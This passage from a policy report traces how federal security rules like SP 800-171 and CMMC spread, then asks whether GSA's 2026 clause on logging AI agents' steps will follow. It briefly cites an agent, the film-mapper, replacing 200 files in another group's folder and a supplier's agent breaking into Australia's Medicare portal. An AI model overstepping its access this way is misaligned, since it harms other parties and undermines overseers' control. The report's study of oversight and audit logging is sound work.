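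The publication became binding on companies through a clause in defence contracts, DFARS 252.204-7012. The Department of Defense (DoD) gave contractors until the end of 2017 to implement the requirements. Contractors also had to put the clause in subcontracts that involved the protected information, so a machine shop three tiers down could have the same duties as the aircraft maker.

For years, hardly anybody checked whether defense contractors met the security requirements. The Department of Defense acknowledges in its acquisition rule, *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2025), that the clause did not let it verify a contractor's security before awarding a contract. The department's inspector general found in 2019 that companies were not implementing the requirements consistently, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit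 agency.

From late 2020, contractors had to assess their own security and give the Department of Defense their score. A company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for most requirements it has not met, so the lowest possible score is −203. National Law Review's *A Growing Trend* (2026) describes a Navy contractor that gave itself the full 110, while government assessors gave it −170.

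### The certification programme

In the defence act for fiscal 2020, Congress told DoD to develop a consistent framework for contractors' cybersecurity. The result was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which mostly adds checks to duties that contractors already had.

| Level | Information involved | Requirements | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information that is not for public release | 15 | The company, every year |
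| 2 | CUI | 110 | The company or, for defence-related CUI, an accredited outside firm, every three years |
| 3 | Critical CUI | 110, plus 24 stricter ones | DoD's own assessors, every three years |

A company official must also affirm each year that the company still complies. This makes a particular person responsible for the statement, even at levels that don't require an outside assessment.

The CMMC programme took more than five years to reach contracts. The Department of Defense (DoD) introduced it in 2020 with five levels. According to HSToday's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II, Launches 60-Day Review* (2026), the Biden administration reviewed it in 2021, cut the levels to three and then spent about three years on the regulations. DoD's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) provided for four phases over three years and made meeting the required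 level a condition of winning a contract. The first phase, mainly self-assessments, began on 10 November 2025. Outside assessments were due to become widespread a year later.

DoD estimated that the acquisition rule would eventually affect 337,968 organisations, 229,818 of them small. It started with 28,164 companies that win relevant contracts in a typical year, assumed two bidders for each award, and added five subcontractors for each bidder:

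```
28,164 × 2 × (1 + 5) = 337,968
```

DoD does not track losing bidders or subcontractors, so both multipliers are guesses. The sum also counts a subcontractor again each time it appears in another bid. GAO puts the number of companies in the defence industry at about 200,000.

The cost estimates differ even more, mainly because they measure different things:

| Source | Estimate | What it covers |
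|---|---|---|
| DoD's acquisition rule | About $40 million a year for companies and government together | Filing and checking results, without the assessments |
| DoD's 2021 framework, as GAO reports it | $4,042 to $117,768 | One assessment, depending on the type |
| Small Business Administration | About $388,600 | A small business that may assess itself |
| Small Business Administration | $593,800 | A small business that needs an outside assessor |
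| A quote to one five-person company | Just under $200,000 | Preparation, an outside assessment and any repairs |

The first figure is little more than $100 per organisation a year because it covers tasks such as entering a score in a database, which DoD expects to take five minutes.

### Why DoD stopped halfway

On 13 July 2026, DoD suspended the second phase. The Department of War's *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026) cites "prohibitive compliance costs" and argues that the programme was driving innovative companies out of defence work. Small suppliers had also complained of long waits for outside assessments, according to Reuters' *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits*. GAO had warned in March that DoD had no documented plan for a shortage of assessors, and only 92 firms were authorized to do these assessments in December 2025.

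MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2, DOD CIO Says More Work* reports that a binding instruction on 3 September directed contracting officers to remove requirements for outside assessments. The pause in CMMC Phase 2 was still in force when small contractors testified to Congress on 18 November. Self-assessments continue, and the older clause still applies. Mondaq's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements And Launches Review Of Cybersecurity Certification* (2026) lists the duties under that clause, which include reporting incidents, preserving images of affected systems and passing the clause on to certain subcontractors.

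Certification probably did not cause most of the expense. The Small Business Administration's figures show that a company that assesses itself still pays about two-thirds as much as one that hires an assessor, although the two groups may differ in other ways. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, a blog post by a company that sells compliance services, summarises press reports on 997 responses to DoD's review. Respondents often complained about software licences, specialised systems, documentation and uncertainty over which information needs protection. Companies have had to do most of this work since the older clause took effect. If the reports are right, removing the outside check saves less than the announcement implied, unless companies also stop doing the work.

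Clearer marking of controlled unclassified information (CUI) might save more. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports testimony that companies sometimes secure an entire package of data because nobody has identified the small part that needs protection. DoD's task force also discussed restarting the second phase in a narrower form, but had not set a date.

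DoD's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, raised another objection, that compliance shows a company's state at one moment and is not the same as security. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessors and so depends on the programme, insists that nothing can replace third-party checks. Both can be right, because an assessment every three years will miss a control that somebody switches off in between, but would probably have caught a company that claimed 110 points when its correct score was −170.

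### Flow-down after the pause

Large contractors can keep demanding certificates even though DoD has stopped. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026) reports a summer 2026 survey by the assessment firm Redspin, in which only 23.3% of prime contractors were relaxing the second-phase requirements for their subcontractors and 39.5% were still deciding. Redspin sells assessments, and companies that care about certification may have been more likely to respond. Even so, large contractors have their own reason to keep demanding certificates, because a supplier's leak can damage their business.

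Flow-down also has a built-in weakness, because DoD has no contract with a subcontractor and relies on the company above it to enforce the terms. That company cannot see the subcontractor's score in DoD's database and has to ask for it. Each further tier adds another company that has to pass the requirement on correctly.

Universities with defence contracts are subject to the same security rules as companies. EDUCAUSE, an association for university technology staff, asked DoD for more flexible requirements and better access to the department's experts (Cummings, 2026, *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*). A university may have one project that must meet the 110 requirements and hundreds that don't, on networks it built to be open.

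### What happens when the promise is false?

The False Claims Act lets the US government recover up to three times its losses, plus penalties, from anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money. A private person can bring the case on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. In October 2021, the Justice Department announced that it would use the act against contractors and grant recipients that misrepresent their cybersecurity. Mondaq's *False Claims Act Enforcement* reports nine such settlements in fiscal 2025, worth more than $52 million, and lists universities among the organisations that have settled since 2021.

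In October 2024, Pennsylvania State University agreed to pay $1.25 million to settle government allegations that it had failed to implement required security controls under 15 contracts or subcontracts with DoD and NASA, and had misstated when it would do so. In September 2025, Georgia Tech's research corporation agreed to pay $875,000 to settle allegations that one laboratory had run without antivirus software until December 2021, and that the university had submitted a security score of 98 for a campus-wide system that did not exist. Neither settlement determined whether the allegations were true, and Georgia Tech had replied that the government told it the research needed no cybersecurity restrictions.

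Larger settlements followed in 2026. Honeywell Aerospace agreed in September to pay $2,042,518, according to the Department of Justice's *Honeywell Aerospace Inc. Agrees to Pay Over $2M to Settle False Claims* (2026). In November, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, two related aerospace equipment makers, agreed to pay $13 million, the most so far in a public case of this kind. Their former security director, who raised the problems internally before bringing the case, will receive $2.35 million. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Secures $13 Million From DoD Contractor In Largest Cybersecurity FCA Resolution* (2026) counts 17 settlements from 2021 through this one, 11 of which began with a whistleblower. The alleged false promise was enough for the case, so the government did not need to allege a breach of the companies' systems.

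The same month, Johnson Controls agreed to pay $5 million over contracts with several agencies, including the Department of Energy, as Crowell & Moring's *Two New FCA Cybersecurity Settlements Highlight The Importance Of Mastering The Basics* (2026) reports. This kind of enforcement therefore already extends to the department that oversees the national laboratories.

The Johnson Controls case brings the total to 18 settlements in five years, which is few for an industry of about 200,000 companies, and the cases depend heavily on insiders who are willing to sue. Another weakness in the legal theory is that the government has to show that the broken promise was material, roughly that it would have refused to pay had it known. Settlements leave that question open, and the answer may depend on what the government was buying. But Skadden's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026) argues that the pause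 has increased the risk for contractors, since DoD now relies mainly on their own statements.

### Research grants and the human-subjects rule

In 1991, fifteen federal departments and agencies adopted the Common Rule, a shared set of protections for people who take part in research. A university that receives federal money for such research must have a review board approve each study the rule covers, and researchers must normally obtain informed consent. The university gives the government a written assurance that it will comply.

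The rule covers only research that a federal agency conducts or supports. Separate rules cover drugs and medical devices. For many years, the assurance form also had a box that universities could tick to promise to apply the rule to all their human research, whoever funded it. Many did, because one procedure was simpler to run than two and few universities wanted to explain why volunteers in privately funded studies had less protection.

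The promise exposed universities to federal enforcement of the rule in studies that had no federal money. Some universities later withdrew it but kept similar protections as their own policy, which let them simplify reviews of low-risk studies. When the government revised the rule in 2017, it said it would remove the box from the form. By then, review boards were a normal part of university research and no longer depended on the form.

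The government can also withhold funding. In July 2001, after a healthy volunteer died in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University, officials suspended nearly all of the university's federally funded research on people for several days. A suspension like that affects hundreds of researchers who weren't at fault, so departments within a university have strong reasons to police one another.

### Access to genomic data

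The National Institutes of Health (NIH) controls large collections of human genetic data that scientists cannot easily get elsewhere. Since 25 January 2025, researchers who request or renew access to these collections have had to attest that the systems holding the data comply with SP 800-171 or an equivalent international standard. The condition applies even if NIH does not fund the work, and it covers companies and foreign institutions as well as US universities.

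A guideline that NIST wrote for government contractors has therefore reached hospital laboratories with no government contract. NIH only had to refer to it, which is much quicker than writing its own security rules. The terms were not written for AI agents, but a laboratory that used an agent to analyse these data would have to run it on a compliant system. If the agent sent the data to an outside company's model, that company's systems could fall under the terms too.

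NIH accepts an institution's own attestation of compliance without requiring an outside assessor to confirm it. Its main sanction is to withdraw access, which could end a research project. The history of self-assessment in defence suggests that some attestations will be wrong, though there seem to be no published figures on how many.

### When following a voluntary framework becomes a legal defence

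President Obama ordered NIST in February 2013 to develop a framework for protecting critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks. A year later, NIST published the Cybersecurity Framework, which includes a list of security outcomes. Its use was voluntary for companies, but a 2017 executive order required federal agencies to use it.

Several states have given companies a legal reason to adopt federal security frameworks. When people sue a company over a data breach, the court may have to decide whether the company took reasonable care. Under an Ohio law that took effect in November 2018, a company can defend itself against some of these claims by showing that its written security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework. These frameworks include NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, SP 800-171 and SP 800-53, as well as FedRAMP. If NIST revises a framework, the company has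 a year to conform to the new version.

Utah passed a similar law in 2021. Connecticut's law of the same year protects companies that follow a recognised security framework from punitive damages, and Texas gave small businesses comparable protection in 2025. Florida's governor vetoed a broader bill in 2024, so states disagree on how much protection a company should earn by following a framework. Congress applied the approach to healthcare in January 2021, when it told regulators to consider whether an organisation had followed recognised security practices for the past year before deciding on a fine.

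These laws reward compliance but do not require it. Ohio's law expressly avoids setting a minimum standard. Courts appear to have had few chances to apply the defences, so it is hard to know how much evidence a company would need. An outcome such as "manage access permissions" is also more open to dispute than a named control that an assessor has tested.

Insurers can enforce security promises directly. In 2022, the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a manufacturer's cyber policy, alleging that the company had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication, a login check that needs more than a password. Within weeks, the two sides agreed to cancel the policy. The dispute shows how a statement on an application form can become a binding condition, although it concerned only one control and did not involve a federal framework.

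### A software requirement that did not last

The government tried to improve the security of the software it buys in a similar way. In September 2022, the White House budget office told agencies to use only software whose makers attested that they followed secure development practices from NIST. These practices included protecting the systems used to build the software and tracking components from other sources. A company executive would sign the attestation.

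The government published the final attestation form in March 2024 and set deadlines of June for critical software and September for the rest. In January 2025, the Biden administration ordered steps towards checking the attestations centrally. The Trump administration removed that part of the order in June 2025. On 23 January 2026, the budget office rescinded the 2022 policy, describing it as unproven and burdensome. Agencies may still ask for the form but no longer have to.

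NIST's secure development practices remain available, and some companies presumably kept the improvements they made. But the common requirement lasted less than two years after its first deadline, and no outsider routinely checked the signed statements. Few suppliers had time to make the form a standard condition for their own suppliers.

### Which rules spread?

| Case | What gives the government leverage | Can somebody test compliance? | Who checks | Penalty | Has support lasted? |
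|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP | Cloud purchases | Yes, against specific controls | Accredited firms and agencies | No authorization, so fewer federal customers | Yes, and in law since 2022 |
| SP 800-171 and CMMC | Defence purchases | Yes, against 110 requirements | Mostly the company, with outside checks paused | Lost contracts and False Claims Act cases | Yes for the requirements, no for outside checks |
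| Human-subjects rule | Research grants | Partly, through approvals and consent records | Review boards, under federal oversight | Suspension of research | Yes, since 1991 |
| NIH data terms | Data that others lack | Yes, against SP 800-171 | The institution | Loss of access | Too recent to know |
| Cybersecurity Framework | Little over private companies | Only loosely | Nobody, unless a customer or court asks | None of its own | Yes, since 2014 |
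| Software attestation | Software purchases | Partly, against broad practices | Mostly the software maker | Lost sales and possible False Claims Act cases | No |

When the federal government wanted the same specific security protections from every organisation, it relied on its buying power or its control of something just as valuable, such as data, which it could withhold. The Cybersecurity Framework spread without that leverage, helped by being free and flexible, but companies can adopt as much or as little of it as they like.

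Testable controls let other organisations reuse a rule. Ohio and NIH could both refer to SP 800-171 because it already contained requirements that a company could be assessed against. Certification then gives outsiders a reason to trust the result, but its cost falls hardest on small firms, and a shortage of certifiers can delay the whole scheme. The human-subjects rule relied on a review board inside each institution and a regulator that could halt the work, rather than on certification by outside firms.

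Penalties matter most where organisations report on their own compliance. The defence clause existed for years before the Justice Department began to pursue false cybersecurity promises systematically, and the inspector general found poor compliance during that period. Enforcement has since grown, but nobody has shown how much it changed companies' behaviour, and six cases are too few to separate its effect from that of the other conditions.

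Continued political support is the hardest condition to secure in advance. The software attestation requirement was based on a memo from the budget office, and another memo ended it. CMMC was backed by an act of Congress and two full regulations, but the administration that first put it into contracts suspended its main check eight months later. The 110 requirements survived because they were already in the contracts, and many large contractors had their own reasons to keep asking for proof.

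## Will federal rules for agents spread in the same way?

One federal contract clause already covers the actions of AI agents. Since 19 October 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the US government, has required suppliers under new contracts for language-model systems to give federal customers a record of the steps those systems take. No federal clause seems to require an agent to have its own identity, or access that ends with its task. Such requirements may follow, and may then spread to organisations that sell nothing to the government.

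### What GSA's clause requires

GSA published a broad first draft of the clause in March 2026, a narrower one in June and the final text on 28 September. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) explains that the clause applies only when the government buys a system in which a language model is a "material feature" and government data go directly into the model or come out of it. A contractor that uses agents only in its own back office is exempt.

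MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* describes the duties that matter most for agents. The system must give the government "commercially reasonable means" to oversee it, intervene and trace what it did. A system that uses reasoning, retrieval or "agentic steps" must also summarize the steps it records. If the system has a user interface, users should be able to read the summary on screen. Other programs should be able to collect it, along with an audit trail for administrators.

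If a federal agency bought the film-mapper as a service, the summary for Sunday morning might look like this:

```
03:13  Opened sample notes belonging to another group
03:14  Replaced 200 files in that group's folder
03:18  Submitted an analysis job to the supercomputer
```

The agency could tell from this that something had gone wrong, but not whose authority the agent had used or which rule had allowed the replacement. The clause sensibly does not require the model's internal reasoning, since a model's written reasoning can omit what influenced it. But requiring suppliers to summarise recorded steps gives them little reason to record more. ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* (2026) reports that contractors must also have audit logging systems, so how much an agency can learn will depend largely on how detailed a log it demands.

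Suppliers must report security incidents that may affect government data within 72 hours of discovering them. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, they must also report within seven days any material change that weakens the model's guardrails or behavioural constraints. The second duty is especially useful for agents, because a new model can change their behaviour. Both duties protect the customer, so if a supplier's agent broke into somebody else's system, as OpenAI's did with Australia's Medicare portal, the clause would not entitle the victim to a warning.

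Mondaq points out that the clause excludes metadata and logs from its definition of data outputs. The government therefore owns what the system produces but does not automatically own the record of how the system produced it. An agency may still have a legal duty to keep that record. In August, the National Archives explained in *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026) how agencies should decide whether AI inputs, outputs and audit trails are federal records. An agency that needs the audit trail would be wise to copy it before the contract ends.

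GSA introduced the clause as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. Under the memo that approves these deviations, *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026), each one stays in force until GSA rescinds it or writes it into the regulation. GSA could use a deviation to add a requirement for agent identities fairly quickly, but it could drop the existing requirements just as quickly.

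### The other federal vehicles

| Vehicle | State in early December 2026 | What it covers on agents, logs or access |
|---|---|---|
| Budget office memos M-25-21 and M-25-22, on using and buying AI | In force since April 2025 | Risk practices and purchasing in general |
| Budget office memo M-26-04, on buying language models | In force since December 2025, for two years unless extended | Documents about the model, not records of its actions |
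| Sections 1512 and 1513 of the 2026 defence act | Law since December 2025, with no AI security framework apparently published | Unauthorised access, as one risk among several |
| GSA's clause | In force since 19 October 2026 | Agentic steps, audit trails and access to government data |
| FedRAMP | A priority route for AI services since August 2025 | General security requirements for cloud services |
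| Genesis Mission partner agreements | Agreements announced with 24 organisations | No published terms on agents, as far as is known |

The memos from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, are instructions to federal agencies and affect companies only through what those agencies buy. M-25-21 requires minimum risk practices for "high-impact" AI. According to MeriTalk, the memo defines this as AI that could have significant effects when deployed. An agent that decides benefit claims might qualify, but one that tidies files probably would not.

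M-26-04 requires more of suppliers. Its main purpose is to keep what the administration calls ideological bias out of the models the government buys, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid To Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025). GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight* reports that agencies must obtain usage policies, a way for users to send feedback, and model and system cards, which describe a model's training, risk measures and test scores. A model card could help an agency choose between suppliers, but it would not record an agent's actions, such as what the film-mapper did on Sunday.

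Congress has given the Department of Defense (DoD) a much stronger tool. Mondaq's *CMMC for AI* explains that section 1513 of the 2026 defence act directs DoD to write a security framework for the AI it acquires, and then add it to defence contract rules and CMMC, the certification programme for defence contractors. Companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for DoD would have to comply. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) adds that DoD must weigh the costs of its requirements against their benefits. Section 1512 covers the AI that DoD itself uses. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* lists unauthorised access among the risks that DoD's policy for this AI must address.

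Congress has told DoD to extend CMMC, but less than seven months after the act became law, DoD suspended most of the programme's outside assessments. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reported that in September DoD was still studying contractors' complaints to decide how to change the programme.

The same act also limits how far defence rules can spread. Under sections 1821 and 1824, DoD must list the defence-specific clauses that may apply to commercial products, and it cannot require contractors to pass any other such clause on to commercial subcontractors (Mondaq's *FY2026 NDAA Aims To Bolster Commercial Acquisition, Reduce Bid Protests*). Most agents are commercial products, so a rule on agents that was missing from the list could bind the aircraft maker but not the software company.

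FedRAMP's priority route is for conversational AI that federal workers use routinely (GSA, 2025), so it suits a chat assistant better than an agent with access to many systems. FedRAMP has also introduced a faster process, 20x, which judges cloud services by "Key Security Indicators" and lets suppliers automate some of the checks. NIST's planned agent overlays will adapt the controls in SP 800-53, so FedRAMP would have to translate an overlay into its own indicators before it could affect a 20x certification. Adoption would be simpler in the older FedRAMP process, which uses SP 800-53 directly.

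FedRAMP (2026) now lists the outside services within each certified product and shows which of them are also certified. Someone buying an agent could use the list to check whether it sends data to an uncertified model host.

### How agents compare with the earlier cases

Of the conditions that helped earlier rules spread, federal buying power is the one most clearly in place for agents. GSA's clause overrides a supplier's own commercial terms, which an ordinary customer of a large AI company would find hard to do.

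The requirements for agents are harder to test. An assessor can check whether a defence contractor uses multi-factor authentication, but two competent assessors could disagree about whether an agent's traceability is "commercially reasonable". The agent overlays might eventually provide a more exact test.

It is also unclear who would check compliance. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) explains that a contractor must vet subcontractors that handle government data, but may rely on their signed statements or on existing FedRAMP, audit or certification documents. Those documents can show that a cloud service is well protected against intruders even if no one has tested whether an agent inside it can act beyond its task.

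On paper, the government can suspend use of the model at any time, and a company that knowingly made false promises about its logs could face a False Claims Act case. In *AI supply chain and security*, the law firm Freshfields expects AI to follow the same course as defence cybersecurity, with companies that neglect the terms they accepted paying settlements and those that prepare early gaining an advantage.

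Political support is the least certain condition. OMB's newest memo expires unless the budget director extends it, and GSA's clause became narrower with each draft.

### One requirement's path from NIST to a private auditor

Suppose NIST publishes a final agent overlay that requires every log entry to name both the agent and the person it acts for. The following account of how that requirement could reach a private hospital is invented.

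Publication alone would not bind any company. The requirement would become binding if, for example, a federal health agency cited the overlay in a contract for an agent that sorts insurance claims. A contracting officer could probably do this for a single purchase without any new rule. To make it routine, GSA would have to amend its clause, which does not cite the overlays.

GSA's own rules would complicate this step. Koses's memo lets officers add new terms to an existing contract only "with appropriate consideration", so the supplier must get something in return. The memo also prevents GSA's regulation from requiring contractors to provide a certification unless federal procurement law allows it. GSA therefore could not simply copy CMMC's requirement that company officials sign yearly statements.

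The supplier, a cloud company, would then have to rewrite its logging. It might do so for all its customers, because one version is cheaper to maintain than two. If FedRAMP had also adopted the overlay, other agencies could reuse the supplier's certification, which would make the investment more worthwhile. But several large cloud companies already run separate services for the government. If this supplier added the new logs only to its government version, its other customers would not get them.

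If the commercial version got the new logs, the hospital could buy it for its own billing. The hospital's auditor, who knows the overlay from other work, could then pick an altered claim and ask which agent changed it and for whom. The hospital could insist on an answer only if its contract with the supplier gave it that right. HIPAA's existing rules on user identities and activity records would strengthen the auditor's case, but they don't refer to NIST's overlay.

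| Step | State in December 2026 | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| NIST finalises an agent overlay | Planned, with no agent draft listed | NIST may publish it, but publication binds no private company |
| A federal contract cites it | Not yet possible | **None that requires it**, though an officer could probably add it to one contract |
| A cloud supplier adopts it for every customer | Has not happened | **None**, because the federal contract covers only what the government buys |
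| A private customer's auditor asks for it | Has not happened | **None**, unless the private contract provides for it |

A chain like this can easily break. If, for illustration, each of the four steps had a 70% chance of happening once the previous one had, the requirement would have about a 24% chance (0.7⁴) of reaching the hospital. Other routes are shorter. An insurer could ask about the overlay on an application form, or the National Institutes of Health could add it to its terms for genomic data, as it did with SP 800-171.

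The process could also take years. DoD contractors had about two and a half years after publication to implement SP 800-171. At the same pace, an overlay that NIST finished in mid-2027 would become binding on contractors around the end of 2029. By then the agents in use could be very different from those NIST wrote it for.

### How ready are organisations?

Most published figures come from companies that sell a remedy. Kiteworks, a data-security company, surveyed 225 security, IT and risk managers for its 2026 forecast report. It found that 63% of their organisations could not enforce limits on an agent's actions, 60% could not quickly shut down a misbehaving agent, and 55% could not isolate AI systems from the rest of their network.

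A random sample of 225 people would give each percentage a margin of error of about 6 or 7 points. The bigger uncertainties are who chose to answer and whether they knew the answers. A manager who has never tried to stop an agent may wrongly believe that the company can, which would make the true figures worse. A manager may also answer "no" because the company has no agents to stop.

The results fit the finding, cited by Otsuka and colleagues, that nearly half of organisations run agents on shared API keys. Such an organisation would immediately fail the invented overlay's requirement.

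Independent evidence is stronger on what developers disclose. For the 2025 AI Agent Index, academic researchers examined public information on 30 prominent agents. They found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 agents and no information about outside testing for 23. Developers may have run tests without publishing the results, but an auditor cannot use unpublished results, and small customers have little power to demand them.

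The system for checking suppliers is also still growing. The second pilot of FedRAMP 20x, which was open to prioritised AI services among others, received 14 qualifying submissions, according to FedRAMP (2026). The first suppliers received authorization on 6 March, and six more had it by 27 April. FedScoop's *FedRAMP 20x widely available to cloud services* reports that FedRAMP has since opened the process widely, so these numbers are not a reliable measure of its present capacity. But they suggest that a sudden demand for agent assessments could create a queue like the one that delayed small defence suppliers.

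### Who would pay?

Much of the cost of compliance is the same whatever a company's size. If a register of agents, better logs and a yearly assessment cost $100,000, that would be 2% of annual revenue for a firm with revenue of $5 million and 0.002% for one with $5 billion. The $100,000 is an assumption, because nobody seems to have published a reliable estimate for agents. The actual figure would depend heavily on whether a company's login system can already give agents their own identities.

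Small integrators, which build products on another company's model, have an additional problem because they remain responsible under GSA's clause even when they don't control the model. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) objected to the June draft because integrators cannot compel a developer to disclose its model's intermediate steps. The final clause eases this by requiring only a summary of recorded steps. An integrator still needs the developer to report incidents and model changes on time, and a five-person company will struggle to negotiate that with a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

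PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, asked GSA to phase in the clause and reduce potentially disproportionate burdens. GSA narrowed the clause's scope instead. FedScoop reports that GSA also capped a contractor's liability for decommissioning costs at 25% of the affected order when the government ends a contract for cause. The cap makes a small supplier's worst outcome more predictable but does not reduce the cost of complying.

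Universities would probably encounter agent rules through research grants or access to data, since few of them sell AI to the government. Many laboratories write their own harnesses, so they have no supplier to build the logs. The only person who understands how the film-mapper records its actions may be a postdoctoral researcher who leaves after two years. A harness that many universities maintained together would cost each of them much less, and the Genesis platform would be an obvious place to offer one.

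The effect on open-source projects depends mainly on whether a duty applies to the person who wrote the software or to the organisation that runs it. A volunteer who publishes a harness has no contract with the government, no income from the software and no access to the customer's logs. In the debate over the June draft, Bruce Andrews of Nvidia argued that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and GSA largely accepted this. The final clause requires contractors to pass its terms on only to subcontractors that handle government data.

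The rules treat open models less evenly. FedScoop explains that contractors need not pass on the foreign-control requirements to developers of fully open models, which publish their architecture, weights, code and data. This exception doesn't cover models that publish only their weights, though PSC had called the duties for their developers unworkable. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) exempts models that agencies obtain under a free open-source licence, but still tells agencies to examine them before use. Free software can therefore still create compliance work for whoever installs it.

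### Could voluntary guidance become the legal standard of care?

When one organisation's carelessness harms another, a US court usually asks what a reasonably careful organisation would have done. Even voluntary guidance can help answer that question. Some lawyers expect federal AI requirements to gain influence this way. Mondaq's *CMMC for AI* says DoD's framework could become a de facto standard well beyond defence, because DoD buys so much.

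Courts can also expect more than an industry's usual practice. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but with working radios the crews would have heard a warning. A company that lost another firm's data through an agent on a shared key could face a similar argument. Six national security agencies had advised giving each agent its own identity, and the company could have done so. Showing that nearly half of organisations also used shared keys would not help much.

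The company could reasonably reply that a court should not treat every one of NIST's ten design tenets as a minimum, because NIST acknowledges that current technology does not fully meet them all. The argument for liability is therefore strongest where the company lacked established measures, such as separate credentials and backups the agent cannot reach, and weakest where the problem is still unsolved, such as tracing delegation across several companies. No court appears to have decided such a case about an agent yet.

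Critics worry that wider requirements would mostly produce documents. A supplier could generate thousands of accurate summaries that no one at the agency read. The inflated self-assessments in defence contracting make this concern credible. An assessor would learn more from a practical test, such as instructing the agent to replace a protected file, then checking that the server blocked the attempt and that it appeared in the log.

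Rules could also come too early. Mondaq's *The General Services Administration's LLM Rewrite Shifts The Problem To Implementation* (2026) warned that the June draft imposed obligations that AI systems might be unable to meet. The technical formats for identity and logging are still changing, so a contract that prescribed one now could oblige suppliers to maintain an obsolete format. A safer contract would require the log to identify the agent and the person, but leave the format open until the standards settle.

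Whatever the rules contain, large vendors may benefit because they can afford to comply first. FedRAMP's priority route favours products that already have government demand and can meet the requirements within two months. The first service on FedRAMP's list was OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise. But a small, little-known supplier that can afford a certificate may benefit from it more than OpenAI does, because the certificate gives buyers who don't know the supplier a reason to trust it.

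Detailed agent rules would also fit poorly with the administration's policy on regulation. The White House (2025) presented OMB's April 2025 memos as a way to remove "unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions". Koses's memo directs GSA to minimise rules that are neither based in a statute or executive order nor essential to sound procurement. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a July House proposal that would limit the clauses DoD can apply to commercial products.

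Yet GSA introduced its AI clause through the same memo that calls for fewer rules. The administration appears willing to set detailed terms for what the government buys while opposing broad duties on companies. A rule that every agent sold to the government must have its own identity could fit that approach, especially if suppliers can meet it with login standards they already use. The next opportunity to propose such a rule would be the public comment period that GSA has promised before it writes the clause into its permanent regulation. GSA has not set a date for it.
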